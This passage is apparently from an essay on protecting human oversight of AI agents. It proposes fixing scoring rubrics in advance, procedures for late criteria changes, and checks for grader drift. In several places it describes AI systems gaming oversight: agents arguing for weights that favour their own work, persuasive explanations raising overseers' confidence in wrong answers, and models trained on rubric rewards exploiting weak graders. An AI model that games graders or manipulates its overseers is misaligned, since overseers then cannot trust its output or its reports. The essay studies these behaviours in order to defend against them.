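One EvalGen participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Whether 20 is enough depends on how rare the failures are. If a failure occurs in a proportion *p* of outputs, the chance that *n* independent outputs include at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Twenty examples therefore have an 88% chance of including a failure that occurs in 10% of outputs, but only a 33% chance of including one that occurs in 2%. A sample of 200 raises the latter chance to 98%. Someone still has to notice the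 failure, and the people who know the work best are the most likely to do so.

The hospital should test the revised rubric on a second set of practice changes. *Evalet* (2025), a study of a tool for evaluating AI outputs, did this with criteria that participants had refined to fix an AI judge's mistakes. The researchers generated new outputs, found some that triggered the same mistakes under the original criteria, and checked whether the refined criteria corrected them. The second set should also include ordinary changes, because a criterion that catches one bad change may also reject several good ones. The hospital can also repeat an item from the first set, as Zhang, Wang and Chen advise, to check how consistently the overseer scores it.

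Practice makes surprises less likely when the overseer opens the new plan after the freeze, but it can't rule them out, so the hospital still needs rules for accepting a late change to the criteria. And if the hospital switches agents, it should repeat the exercise before the new agent submits anything for approval, because twenty changes by last year's agent may teach it little about one that makes different mistakes.

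## Deciding whether to revise the criteria after exposure

Suppose that after reading the agent's summary, the overseer of the hospital's booking system wants to add a criterion for the missing interpreter field. The overseer also wants to raise the weight of time saved from 20% to 30%, because the reception desk is short of staff. Neither a ban on late changes nor a rule that accepts any change with a stated reason would distinguish between the two. Scientists who preregister their studies have a similar problem, and they disagree about how much harm an honest deviation does.

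### Can a test survive an honest deviation?

The dispute is about severity. A claim passes a severe test if it would very probably have failed the test had it been false. A marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole hasn't passed a severe test, because a bad marksman would have hit the bullseye too. Validity, which here means that the method suits the question and the data, is a separate matter.

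*When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (Lakens, 2024) argues that a deviation can make a conclusion more valid even when it makes the test less severe, and that some deviations increase both validity and severity. Researchers may need to deviate when something unforeseen happens, when the plan contains an error or a gap, or when an assumption or background theory behind it turns out to be false. For example, the standard *t*-test for comparing two averages assumes that both groups vary equally. If the plan specifies this test but one group turns out to vary far more, Welch's *t*-test suits the data better. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021) similarly warns that strict preregistration can lock researchers into a faulty plan.

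The same thing could happen at the hospital. Its rubric might treat a successful restoration on a test server as proof that staff can restore the real system. If the overseer then learns that the test server holds only a tenth of the bookings, following the rubric would produce a score the overseer knows is unreliable.

Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, replies that severity, as Lakens uses the term, depends on how often the whole procedure would give misleading results if repeated on many samples. If a researcher would use the standard test on some samples and Welch's on others, the procedure contains two tests, and each extra test raises the chance of a false positive, as with the jelly beans. But researchers who will deviate whenever they find a good reason can't say how many tests their procedure contains, so nobody can calculate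 its error rate, even by reading the plan. The same applies to a study that followed its plan exactly, if the researcher would have departed from it had the data looked different.

Rubin accepts that a detailed plan helps others judge a test's severity when researchers treat the plan as fixed. He thinks this suits work such as factory quality control, where people already understand the conditions well. In research, a fixed plan will sometimes be wrong for the sample, but a flexible plan has an unknown error rate. He also worries that committing to a plan makes researchers less willing to listen to good criticism of it.

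Lakens has the stronger argument about routine deviations. Rubin treats the researcher as someone who runs every test and claims success if any one of them succeeds. Each test has about a 5% chance of a false positive. If a researcher runs only one test per sample and picks it for a reason unrelated to which answer it favours, the overall rate stays near 5%, but it rises if the choice depends on the result.

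The overseer is in this situation because an AI system that aims for approval will tend to suggest weights that favour its own output. The reason for the deviation is therefore linked from the start to the answer it produces, so Rubin's worry applies more strongly to AI oversight than to the choice between two *t*-tests.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo developed the account of severity that Lakens relies on. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), a post on the blog Error Statistics, she supports his case for preregistration but adds that people can form a hypothesis after seeing the data and still test it severely. Mayo once found a dent in the fender of her 1976 Camaro and went looking for a car whose tail fin matched it. She used the dent both to form her hypothesis and to test it, but the test was severe because a dent of that shape could hardly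 have come from anything else. Searching a DNA database for a criminal can be severe for the same reason, if false matches are rare enough for the size of the search. If one innocent person in a billion would match, a search of 10 million people has a 1% chance of implicating someone innocent. If one in a million would match, the same search should produce about ten false matches.

The missing interpreter field is like the dent. The agent's summary pointed it out to the overseer, but anyone can find the field on the old form and ask nurses whether they use it. If the field weren't needed, this check would almost certainly reveal that. No comparable check could show that staff time shouldn't count for 30%.

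An overseer should therefore care less about when an idea arose than about whether it could have failed a check. Under Rubin's argument, the hospital should also set its rules for revision in advance, including how many revision requests each decision allows. The hospital can then estimate the error rate of the whole procedure, revisions included. Suppose 5% of unsound software changes pass the original rubric, and a reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of the requests for revisions that would let a rejected unsound change pass. With one request per decision, at most 14.5% of unsound changes get through. With three independent requests, the figure could reach 31%.

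### Late changes in procurement, forensics and medicine

In 2004, the Greek municipality of Alexandroupolis invited bids for a land registry and town planning project. It published three criteria in order of priority but gave no weights. After 13 consultancies had responded, a committee set weights of 60%, 20% and 20% and decided how to award points within each criterion. The winner scored 78, and the runners-up, with 72 and 70, complained that it had won only because of these late choices. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Lianakis & Ors* (2008) that the law did not allow the authority to set the weights and sub-criteria so late.

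An Irish case more closely resembles that of an overseer who reweights criteria after reading an AI system's argument. Ireland's justice department wanted interpreters and translators for asylum cases, and 12 companies bid. On the closing date, the evaluators received a table of weights for an initial review that each would do alone. Four days later, an evaluator who had read some of the bids emailed to propose different weights. Before discussing any bid as a group, the committee then cut the weight of qualifications and experience from 30% to 25% and raised that of the "suitability of proposed arrangements" from 10% to 15%.

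In *European Commission v Ireland* (2010), the court ruled against Ireland because a committee had changed the weights used to judge bids. Ireland argued that the change was minor and that the same company would have won under the old weights, but the court found it sufficient that, when the committee made the change, nobody could rule out that it would disadvantage a bidder. The court did not object to the original weights, although the evaluators received them only on the closing date. This type of contract was exempt from the duty to publish weights, and there was no evidence that anyone had opened the bids before the weights were set.

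The court allows more freedom over how evaluators apply their criteria. Under *TNS Dimarso* (2016), an authority doesn't have to publish its evaluation method. It should normally settle the method before opening the bids, to avoid any risk of favouritism. It may settle it afterwards if it can show why it couldn't do so earlier. In either case, the method must not change the criteria or their weights.

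That limit is easy to break by accident. In the *Dimarso* case, the Flemish government had given quality and price equal weight in choosing a company to survey housing. The evaluators rated quality as high, satisfactory or low, and three of the four bids received "high", so price alone decided between those three. The court observed that this could give price more influence than its published 50% weight, and left the Belgian court to check whether it had. The hospital could make the same mistake by replacing its reversibility scores with "acceptable" and "unacceptable". If both database plans counted as acceptable, Plan A would lose its 1.5-point advantage on reversibility and Plan B would win by one point, even though reversibility's official weight would still be 30%.

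Procurement law exists partly to treat bidders fairly. The hospital doesn't owe an AI agent that fairness, but one of the court's tests is still useful. An authority may set weights late for the parts of a published criterion if this doesn't change the criteria, wouldn't have affected how companies prepared their bids, and doesn't rest on anything likely to discriminate against one of them. The second condition matters here because an agent that had known about the need for interpreters would have built a different form. If the hospital adds that criterion, it should let the agent fix the form and resubmit it.

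Forensic scientists worry about a different kind of exposure. An examiner who has seen a suspect's fingerprint may begin to find its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. This circular reasoning contributed to the FBI's Mayfield error, in which the bureau wrongly linked an American lawyer to a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. According to *Biased and Biasing* (2025), this was at least part of why the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on examining evidence in a fixed order.

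Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, propose a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first analyses the trace alone and records what it shows. After seeing the suspect's sample, the examiner may revise that analysis, but only within limits, such as a maximum number of changes. The limits are a compromise, meant to guard against circular reasoning while still letting examiners correct real oversights. Examiners must also state how confident they are in their conclusions.

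Overseers could likewise record how confident they are in each weight when they commit to it. If an overseer writes "reversibility 30%, confident" and "time saved 20%, unsure", a later request to lower the weight of reversibility needs more explanation than a request to adjust time saved. An overseer could abuse this by marking every weight "unsure", so the custodian should question any record where every weight is marked that way.

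Clinical trials allow broader changes because the people who make them can't see which treatment the changes will favour. International guidelines for drug trials let statisticians examine the data with the treatment labels hidden, amend the analysis plan and finalise it before anyone reveals the labels. The trial's records include the dates of both steps, finalising the plan and revealing the labels. The statisticians might notice that 15% of patients missed their last blood pressure reading and choose a method for filling the gaps, without knowing whether their choice favours the drug. The blinding can fail, for instance if a distinctive rash reveals who took the drug.

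PsychArchives' *Update your preregistration* sets a similar cutoff for psychology studies. Before researchers have access to their data, they can file a new version of the plan with a new date, and the old one stays on record. Afterwards, they have to report any change as a deviation.

Blinding is harder when there is only one output. If the booking change has failed, the overseer knows that any revision that raises its total will help it pass. But the hospital can give the request to someone who doesn't know whether the change passed or what it scored on any criterion.

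### How much being convinced is worth

An overseer who asks to revise the criteria usually finds the reason convincing. The more often an AI system can make a convincing case for a bad revision, the weaker this is as evidence that the revision is good.

Suppose, for illustration, that overseers consider 1,000 revisions while reading AI arguments, and that only 200 are right, meaning the hospital would still want them after looking at all the facts without pressure. The AI can make a convincing case for 90% of the right revisions and 60% of the wrong ones. An independent reviewer then checks the revisions that convinced the overseers, and passes 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones.

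| Stage | Right revisions | Wrong revisions | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under consideration | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Overseer is convinced | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| Reviewer passes it | 162 | 48 | 77% |

When the overseer is convinced, the chance that the revision is right rises only from 20% to 27%, because the AI is only one and a half times as likely to make a convincing case for a right revision as for a wrong one. The reviewer's check is much more informative, because the reviewer is nine times as likely to pass a right revision as a wrong one. If the reviewer had checked all 1,000 revisions, whether or not they had convinced the overseer, 69% of the ones that passed would have been right.

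The improvement depends on the reviewer's mistakes being independent of the overseer's. If the reviewer reads the same argument and is convinced in exactly the same cases, the share stays at 27%.

The starting figure of 20% also matters. It should be higher for a criterion that counts against the output that prompted it, like the one for interpreters, and lower for a new weight that rescues the agent's own work. If only 5% of such reweightings were right, one that convinced the overseer and passed the check would still have only a 42% chance of being right.

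Whether 77% is enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. A hospital that considers wrongly accepting a revision four times as bad as wrongly refusing one should be more than 80% sure before accepting one, by the same calculation as for a juror's standard of proof.

### A procedure for late changes

The hospital could handle each request in six steps:

1. The overseer writes down the exact change and the reason for it before rescoring anything.
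2. The overseer classifies it as a clarification, a correction, a missing criterion or a changed preference.
3. The overseer answers whether they would still want the change if it hurt the option they favour.
4. The custodian applies the change to past cases.
5. A reviewer who hasn't seen the AI system's argument decides.
6. The overseer reports the verdict under both the old rule and the new one.

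Writing the request first stops the overseer from trying several sets of weights and submitting the one that works. The overseer should also note in the request where the idea came from, including the page if it came from the agent's summary.

The classification determines what evidence the reviewer needs and whether the change can affect the current decision.

| Type of change | Example | What the reviewer looks for | Can it affect this decision? |
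|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The hour for restoring the system starts when technicians begin work | The old wording allowed both readings, and this one fits its purpose | Yes |
| Correction | The rubric says "at least 3" where its authors meant "at most 3" | An earlier draft or the authors' notes | Yes |
| Missing criterion | The form must record the need for an interpreter | Existing rules, records or users that show the need | Yes, but the agent may resubmit |
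| Changed preference | Time saved deserves 30% rather than 20% | No check can settle it | No, only later ones |

None of Lakens's grounds for deviating covers a researcher who comes to care about something else. An AI system can present such a change in preference as a clarification, for example by arguing that "reversibility" was only ever meant to protect staff from disruption. To test this, the custodian can show the old wording to two colleagues who know nothing about the case and ask what it means. If they agree with each other and the proposed clarification differs from their reading, it is a new rule. If the type of request is still unclear, the reviewer should treat it as a changed preference.

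Keeping changed preferences out of the current decision will sometimes seem too strict. The shortage at reception is real and may be a good reason to value staff time more. If so, the people who set the weights can change them for future decisions. If the matter is urgent, the hospital can withdraw the current case, have people who haven't read the agent's summary set new weights, and ask for a fresh submission. This takes a few days, but it prevents an overseer who has just read a persuasive summary from setting the weights.

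The question in step 3 works best with a concrete example. The booking change scored 8 for correctness, 3 for reversibility and 9 for time saved. The overseer can imagine another change that scores 8, 9 and 3, meaning it is easy to undo but saves little time. This change passes with 7.3 under the original weights but fails with 6.7 under the proposed ones. An overseer who would be reluctant to reject it doesn't really believe in the new weights.

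The custodian also applies the revision to real cases, because people can fool themselves about imaginary ones. The old scores are already on file, so testing new weights takes only arithmetic. If the new weights would have approved changes that the hospital was right to reject, the reviewer has a strong reason to refuse the revision. A reweighting that would reverse only the current verdict is also suspicious, because someone may have tailored it to that case. This suspicion doesn't apply to adding a missing criterion, which often matters only in the rare case that exposes the gap.

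The last step shows whether the revision changes the verdict. If the original and revised rules give the same verdict, the overseer can act on it without waiting for the reviewer. Ireland lost its case even though the winner would have been the same, but the hospital, unlike Ireland, doesn't have to protect competing bidders. If the verdicts differ, the original one stands unless the reviewer accepts the change.

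### A sample log entry

Willroth and Atherton (2024), who offer researchers a standard template for reporting deviations, point out that there are many legitimate reasons to deviate. A log should therefore make it as easy to file a good request as to expose a bad one. The entry for the weight of time saved might look like this:

| Part of the entry | What the log says |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the new booking system goes live |
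| Exposure | Overseer opened the agent's summary at 14:05 |
| Request filed | 14:40, before any rescoring |
| Proposed change | Time saved from 20% to 30%, reversibility from 30% to 20% |
| Reason | Reception will be two people short until spring |
| Source of the idea | Page 3 of the agent's summary |
| Type | Overseer says correction, reviewer says changed preference |
| If it hurt the favoured option | Overseer would hesitate to reject a change that scored 8, 9 and 3 |
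| Past cases | Reverses 4 of 20 verdicts, and would have approved a change that another hospital spent a weekend undoing |
| What the reviewer saw | Both sets of weights, the staffing figures and the past cases |
| What the reviewer did not see | The agent's summary, the current scores and the provisional verdict |
| Ruling | Refused for this decision, and passed to the rubric's authors for their next review |
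| Total under the original weights | 6.7, reject |
| Total under the proposed weights | 7.3, approve |
| Final verdict | Reject, and invite the agent to resubmit with a faster way to restore the old system |

The custodian adds the two totals only after the reviewer has ruled. The overseer knew all along that the change had failed by 0.3 points, so the request was not blind and is not logged as blind.

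The request for interpreters would produce a different entry. The overseer classifies it as a missing criterion. The reviewer finds the field on the old form, learns from nurses that they use it every day, and accepts the criterion. The new criterion counts against the booking change, which had already failed without it, and the agent adds the field before resubmitting.

### What the unexposed reviewer doesn't know

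The obvious objection is that this procedure gives the decision to the person who knows least. The reviewer has seen only a page of weights and a sentence about staffing, while the overseer has spent a morning with the test results, the restoration log and the agent's explanation. The reviewer could easily refuse a sound revision without understanding why it matters.

The objection is weaker for the many requests that concern the hospital rather than the agent's work. A reviewer can find out whether nurses use the interpreter field, or what the rubric's authors meant by "at most 3", without reading any code. A nurse who has never heard of the agent may know the most about these questions.

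Other requests depend on technical details. Suppose the agent claims that the rubric penalises lost bookings twice, under both correctness and reversibility. The reviewer has to know how the system loses bookings to judge whether this is true. A technician can explain that in a few neutral sentences, and the custodian can pass on the reviewer's questions. The reviewer then considers the claim without the agent's account of how unfair the double penalty is. Good reasons usually remain convincing when presented this way, while arguments that depend on tone and repetition become much less persuasive.

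Some good reasons will be lost because they are too complicated to summarise. *Biased and Biasing* offers a partial answer from forensic science. It notes that even relevant information can bias people, and recommends releasing it in order, starting with whatever is most objective and least likely to bias. A detective, for example, would watch the camera footage before reading what eyewitnesses said. The hospital's reviewer could likewise rule first from only the request and the neutral summary, and record how confident they are. If they are unsure, the custodian releases the test results and logs, then the output itself, and finally the agent's argument. The reviewer records a ruling at each stage.

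A reviewer who changes their mind after seeing a log can point to the entry that changed it, and someone else can verify that entry. If the ruling changes only after the reviewer reads the agent's argument, the reviewer now counts as exposed. The hospital should then ask which specific fact changed the ruling and have a third person check it. If nobody can name one, the earlier ruling should stand.

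Even so, the reviewer will refuse some revisions that the hospital ought to accept. In the illustration above, the reviewer refused 18 of the 180 right revisions that had convinced the overseer. A refusal usually just delays the revision, because the rubric's authors can adopt it later and the agent can submit again. Delay is more serious when the hospital needs the change quickly, for example because the old system is failing. The hospital can name a reviewer for urgent requests in advance, since an overseer who picks one on the day may pick someone sympathetic.

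An overseer who discovers that a change would expose patients' records should stop it without waiting for permission. The reviewer can decide afterwards whether to add privacy to the rubric. But an overseer who wants to revise the criteria late to approve a change should wait, because staff may not be able to undo the change once it is live.

Small organisations may have nobody free to review a request independently. A colleague from another department, or a counterpart at another hospital, can handle most requests if the neutral summary is good. Failing that, the overseer can wait a day, write the best case against the revision and reread the original record before deciding. This is a much weaker safeguard because the overseer has still read the agent's argument. The overseer should record in the log that no independent person reviewed the request.

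## How a fixed rubric still fails, and how to test for it

Even if the overseer commits to the rubric at 9:40, the custodian locks the record, and nobody asks to revise anything, the hospital can still approve a change it should have rejected or reject a sound one. Some of these failures push verdicts in a predictable direction, which makes them easier to look for.

### Scores can bend when weights can't

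The change to the booking system scored 6.7 and needed 7.0 to pass. An overseer who wants to approve it can adjust the scores to fit that decision, as Sadler says graders often do. Raising correctness from 8 to 9 brings the total to 7.2, and few colleagues would object to a one-point change. These errors favour whatever the overseer already wants, so when an agent argues well for its own work, most of them will be wrongful approvals.

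Even evaluators with nothing at stake can disagree a lot when they use the same rubric. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three raters scored work that participants had produced with AI models, without knowing which model each participant had used. Their scores correlated at only 0.30 on average. One of the tasks was inventing acronyms, so raters should disagree less when the work is more technical and the criteria are clearer.

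The hospital can check its own records for scores nudged over the passing threshold of 7, much as economists look for results that barely reach significance. If the scoring is honest, totals just above 7 should be about as common as totals just below it. Suppose 24 past changes scored within 0.3 points of the threshold and 18 of them passed. If each were equally likely to pass or fail, 18 or more would pass only about 1% of the time. An agent that knows the threshold and stops improving its work once it passes could cause the same pattern, so the hospital should review those scores before blaming the overseer.

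### Flaws that cost no points

A missing criterion usually makes the hospital too lenient, because a change loses no points for a flaw that no criterion covers. It can also make the hospital too strict, when a change has an unusual merit that earns no points, but rubrics seem to leave out flaws more often than merits.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified 12,956 criteria from automatically generated rubrics. Criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that checked whether the content was true, or that penalised something undesirable, carried only 8.6%. The HealthBench rubrics, which physicians wrote, were more balanced, but the split was still 76.1% to 22.5%. This is probably because people can list what a good answer should include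 much more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead.

The hospital requires the agent's explanation to name at least one way the change could fail. An agent could meet this requirement by warning that the form may load slowly on old computers, while leaving out the risk of double bookings. For each criterion that requires something to be present, the rubric's writers can ask what a bad change could contain and still earn the points.

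Omissions from a rubric can also distort comparisons. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean used a 100-point rubric to score 24 AI-written essays and six by school students. The AI essays averaged 18.35 points more, which the study attributes to what this rubric rewards rather than to better writing in every respect.

### Training a model to score well

An omission from a rubric does more damage when an AI system has learned to exploit it. Developers can teach a model to do this by using rubric scores as a training reward, and two studies from 2026 show how far scores can diverge from quality.

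In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics, with the weaker of two AI graders supplying the reward. Every 20 steps, both graders scored the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger grader's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker grader's kept rising to 72%. In a second experiment on scientific questions, the stronger grader's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Strictness alone could explain why the stronger grader gave lower scores, but not why its scores fell while the other grader's rose.

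A fixed rubric can fail partly because weak graders make mistakes, and training teaches the model to exploit them. Mahmoud and colleagues had three leading AI models check each criterion that a weak grader newly credited the trained model with meeting. In medicine, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or gave credit for something the answer only implied.

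A better grader didn't solve the problem, because the rubric itself was incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare answers from before and after training with the better grader. With the rubric, these judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Judgments made without a rubric aren't definitive, and these also came from AI models. But AI judges tend to favour long answers, which makes their preference for the shorter ones more notable.

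One partial remedy is to randomly drop some of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that the model can't rely on any one of them. When Yang, Guo and colleagues dropped about half, the fall on scientific questions shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4. Another, from *RubricArmor* (2026), is to try to repair a rubric's defects before training begins.

A hospital that only approves or rejects finished work still runs a small version of this process if it returns the scores and invites the agent to try again. Each attempt gives an unsound change another chance to pass, so the hospital should limit resubmissions, as it limits revision requests, and check different details each time.

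### Reviewers who become stricter or more lenient

Even with a fixed rubric, changes in how strictly reviewers apply it can push verdicts either way. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent, which reviewers had scored with a single rubric. One reviewer worked alone until late May, when a stricter one joined and took about half of the recordings. On the same batches, the new reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower. This lowered the overall average by about 0.4 standard deviations, so scores levelled off even though the agent was improving. After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August.

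They could make this adjustment because both reviewers had scored part of the same batches. The adjustment also assumes that each reviewer's strictness stayed constant, which may not be true. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) proposes a statistical model in which strictness depends on the quality of whatever the rater scored just before. For example, an ordinary software change might lose a point because it followed an excellent one. The hospital has only one overseer, so it has no colleague's scores to compare and needs some other fixed reference.

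### When an AI applies the rubric

An AI grader may not be using the criteria at all. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this by reversing the meaning of a criterion while leaving the answer unchanged. An answer that meets the criterion "advises the patient to see a doctor" should fail "does not advise the patient to see a doctor". Across 1,000 medical conversations, with answers from two AI models, the verdict reversed in only 16.8% of pairs of original and reversed criteria for one model's answers and 32.2% for the other's.

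They also kept the criterion fixed and compared an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The grader's verdict reversed in 37.7% of 493 pairs. In a third test, a program predicted the grader's verdicts better than chance from the criterion alone, but this could be because some criteria are easier to meet than others.

These figures are weak evidence about the best current graders, because the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria. Some of those criteria may also not have been exact opposites of the originals, since an answer that mentions no dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives an incorrect dose". But the test is cheap, and any organisation that uses an AI grader can run it with criteria that are exact opposites.

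Other AI graders have subtler versions of the problem:

- *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels but kept their descriptions. Graders' scores changed by more than their usual inconsistency could explain.
- *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a verdict on one criterion can depend on which other criteria the grader is checking at the same time.
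- *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gave AI judges rubrics that didn't determine which of two answers was better. Judges picked a winner anyway, often by inventing a rule that the answer meeting more criteria wins. Even a leading reasoning model sometimes left its own trade-off unstated.

The hospital can prevent the last problem by having the AI score each criterion and leaving the total to a calculator. But graders can still differ in strictness. In *Rubricon* (2026), three AI graders applied the same physician-written rubrics to the same saved answers and gave average scores of 74%, 68% and 57%. With a pass mark of 60%, the choice of grader would have decided whether the average score was a pass or a fail.

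Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared 12 AI graders on 977 Brazilian exam essays. The strictest and most lenient graders differed by an average of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, though all 12 correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Correlation ignores constant differences in strictness, so a vendor could truthfully report that a new grader correlates with human scores as well as the old one did, even if far more or far fewer essays pass. Every model version change Sunkavalli tested shifted the scores, by up to 133 points.

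### Does a more elaborate grading method help?

RAND, a policy research organisation, compared five grading methods to test whether better instructions could make AI graders more accurate (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, 2026). The simplest gives the model the whole rubric and asks for one score. The others have an AI rewrite the rubric in more detail, check a list of items one by one, break the rubric into weighted subcriteria, or automatically optimise the instructions.

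The table shows how far GPT-4.1's scores were from the experts' scores on average, as a percentage of the scale. "Split" means weighted subcriteria in the first two rows and a list of items in the last two.

| What the model graded | Whole rubric | Rewritten rubric | Split | Optimised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 20.2 |
| AI responses to harmful requests | 9.8 | 43.6 | 23.5 | 46.9 |
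| Biology answers | 12.0 | 12.9 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| DNA-ordering tasks | 3.8 | 13.3 | 8.6 | 18.8 |

The simplest method usually had the lowest error, and Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default. The optimised instructions probably did badly because the researchers tuned them on AI-generated examples that didn't resemble the real ones.

The experts gave each essay a single overall score, so a method that does the same has an advantage in matching them. The result therefore doesn't contradict the advice to score each criterion separately. On the biology answers, which experts had graded from lists, checking one item at a time reduced the errors of the three cheaper models. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. All five models are also much less capable than current ones.

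An overseer with fixed weights needs a separate score for each criterion, regardless of which method best predicts an overall grade. In an exploratory test, Sunkavalli found that requesting each score in a separate call halved the halo effect. It makes sense to try both methods on outputs that people have already scored, because a more elaborate method can easily be worse.

### Telling a changed agent from a changed grader

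Suppose the agent's software changes score 7.4 on average at the start of a month and 6.9 at the end. Either the agent's work has become worse or the grader has become stricter, and you can't tell which from the scores alone.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a fixed set of outputs that people have already scored to distinguish changes in the grader from changes in the agent or its tasks. The current grader rescores some of these outputs at regular intervals. Because the outputs and human scores never change, a lasting shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores must come from the grader. If the gap stays the same while scores for new work fall, the agent or its tasks have changed. If the gap moves, the grader has changed, and the hospital can't trust the drop in new scores until it has recalibrated the grader.

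Li tested this by replacing one version of Google's Gemini with a slightly more lenient one. With 200 fixed items, and one rescoring for every five new outputs, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. With 50 items and one rescoring for every 20 outputs, it detected the change in only 4.

Rescoring too rarely can also lead to the wrong conclusion. When Li simulated a much stricter grader, using the sparse set of items led to the product being wrongly blamed in 48 of 60 runs. The stricter scores set off the product alarm before the fixed items showed that the grader had changed.

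A team that checks constantly also needs to avoid false alarms. According to Li, the usual practice is to run a 5% significance test after every new score. This raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, because each extra test is another chance of a false positive.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets on each rescored item that the grader has become, say, more lenient. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of turning £1 into £100 is at most 1%, however long the betting goes on. The monitor runs ten such series, one for each direction of change (more lenient or stricter) on each of the five criteria. It raises an alarm when any series reaches £100, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%.

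A hospital that makes a few decisions a month can use a simpler test, such as rescoring a fixed set every quarter and whenever the grader's version changes. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 essays caught four of the five version changes, and that detecting the smallest change would have taken about 100. Rescoring the same essays is efficient because differences in essay quality don't affect the comparison.

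The same method works for people, but overseers may remember an old change and repeat the score they gave it. The custodian can reduce this risk by choosing older cases, altering names and dates, and mixing the cases in with new work.

### Checks an overseer can run

Rescoring can show that a grader hasn't changed, but a grader can be consistently bad. The custodian can test whether overseers catch real problems by adding a known flaw to a sound software change and submitting it among genuine ones with a confident explanation. Some flaws should break a listed criterion, and others should be serious problems the rubric doesn't mention. If the overseer misses the first kind, the scoring is at fault, and if they miss the second, the rubric needs another criterion or a better rule for raising unlisted concerns.

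The test should also include sound changes with clumsy explanations, or an overseer who rejects everything will look vigilant. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) similarly tested errors in both directions by asking education experts to review student work accompanied by a deliberately wrong score, sometimes too harsh and sometimes too lenient. They also varied whether the score was labelled as coming from a person or an AI.

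Catching a few planted flaws is weak evidence that an overseer is reliable. An overseer who catches ten out of ten could still be missing up to 26% of such flaws, at the 95% confidence level. Catching 30 out of 30 would bring that limit below 10%. The custodian must also withdraw each planted change as soon as the overseer gives a verdict, so that it can't go live.

Repeat scoring is easier to arrange. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) sent a random 10% of its items to the same AI graders a second time to measure how much the results varied when nothing had changed. If the hospital's grader gives the booking change 6.7 one day and 7.1 the next, a threshold of 7.0 can't reliably determine whether the change passes.

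Averaging repeated scores makes them more stable, but it doesn't correct a bias. Suppose a grader is 0.8 points too lenient and makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.9. Averaging nine independent scores reduces the random error to 0.3, but the average is still 0.8 points too high. People may even trust the average more because it varies less.

Overseers can also score an output before and after reading the argument for it, which the hospital's log already allows. Separating the stages can show what each contributes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. After they read its explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, but their confidence rose only at this stage.

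In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers give probabilities for questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The freelancers did this before seeing an AI's answer, after seeing it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. Their confidence in the AI's answer rose again after the research, even when the answer was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing that specifically contradicted it.

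A shift in scores is hard to interpret unless someone knows whether the output was sound, as the custodian does for planted cases. If reading the explanation raises an overseer's scores for flawed changes as much as for sound ones, the overseer isn't distinguishing good arguments from bad, and the hospital may do better to withhold the explanation.

### The missing experiment

These checks measure how well the whole procedure works, but not how much fixing the criteria first contributes. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign some people, but not others, to fix their criteria before an AI argues with them. No published trial seems to have done this.

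Several studies come close to testing this. Recchia and colleagues randomly assigned research guidance, which didn't improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues planned for 400 people to judge one AI debate each, with or without features designed to exploit a bias. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared human and AI advisers in a study of 401 participants. Some advisers were always right in the opening rounds, and others were right only half the time. Ebersole did randomise commitment in the child care study, but no AI argued against it.

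*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) is the most worrying precedent. It cites earlier research in which people followed wrong AI advice less often if they had already made a decision themselves. In its own experiment, that protection seemed to disappear when the AI used its explanation to argue that the person's decision was inferior. These people had committed to an answer rather than to criteria, but an AI that argues directly against the weights an overseer has given to the criteria might have the same effect.

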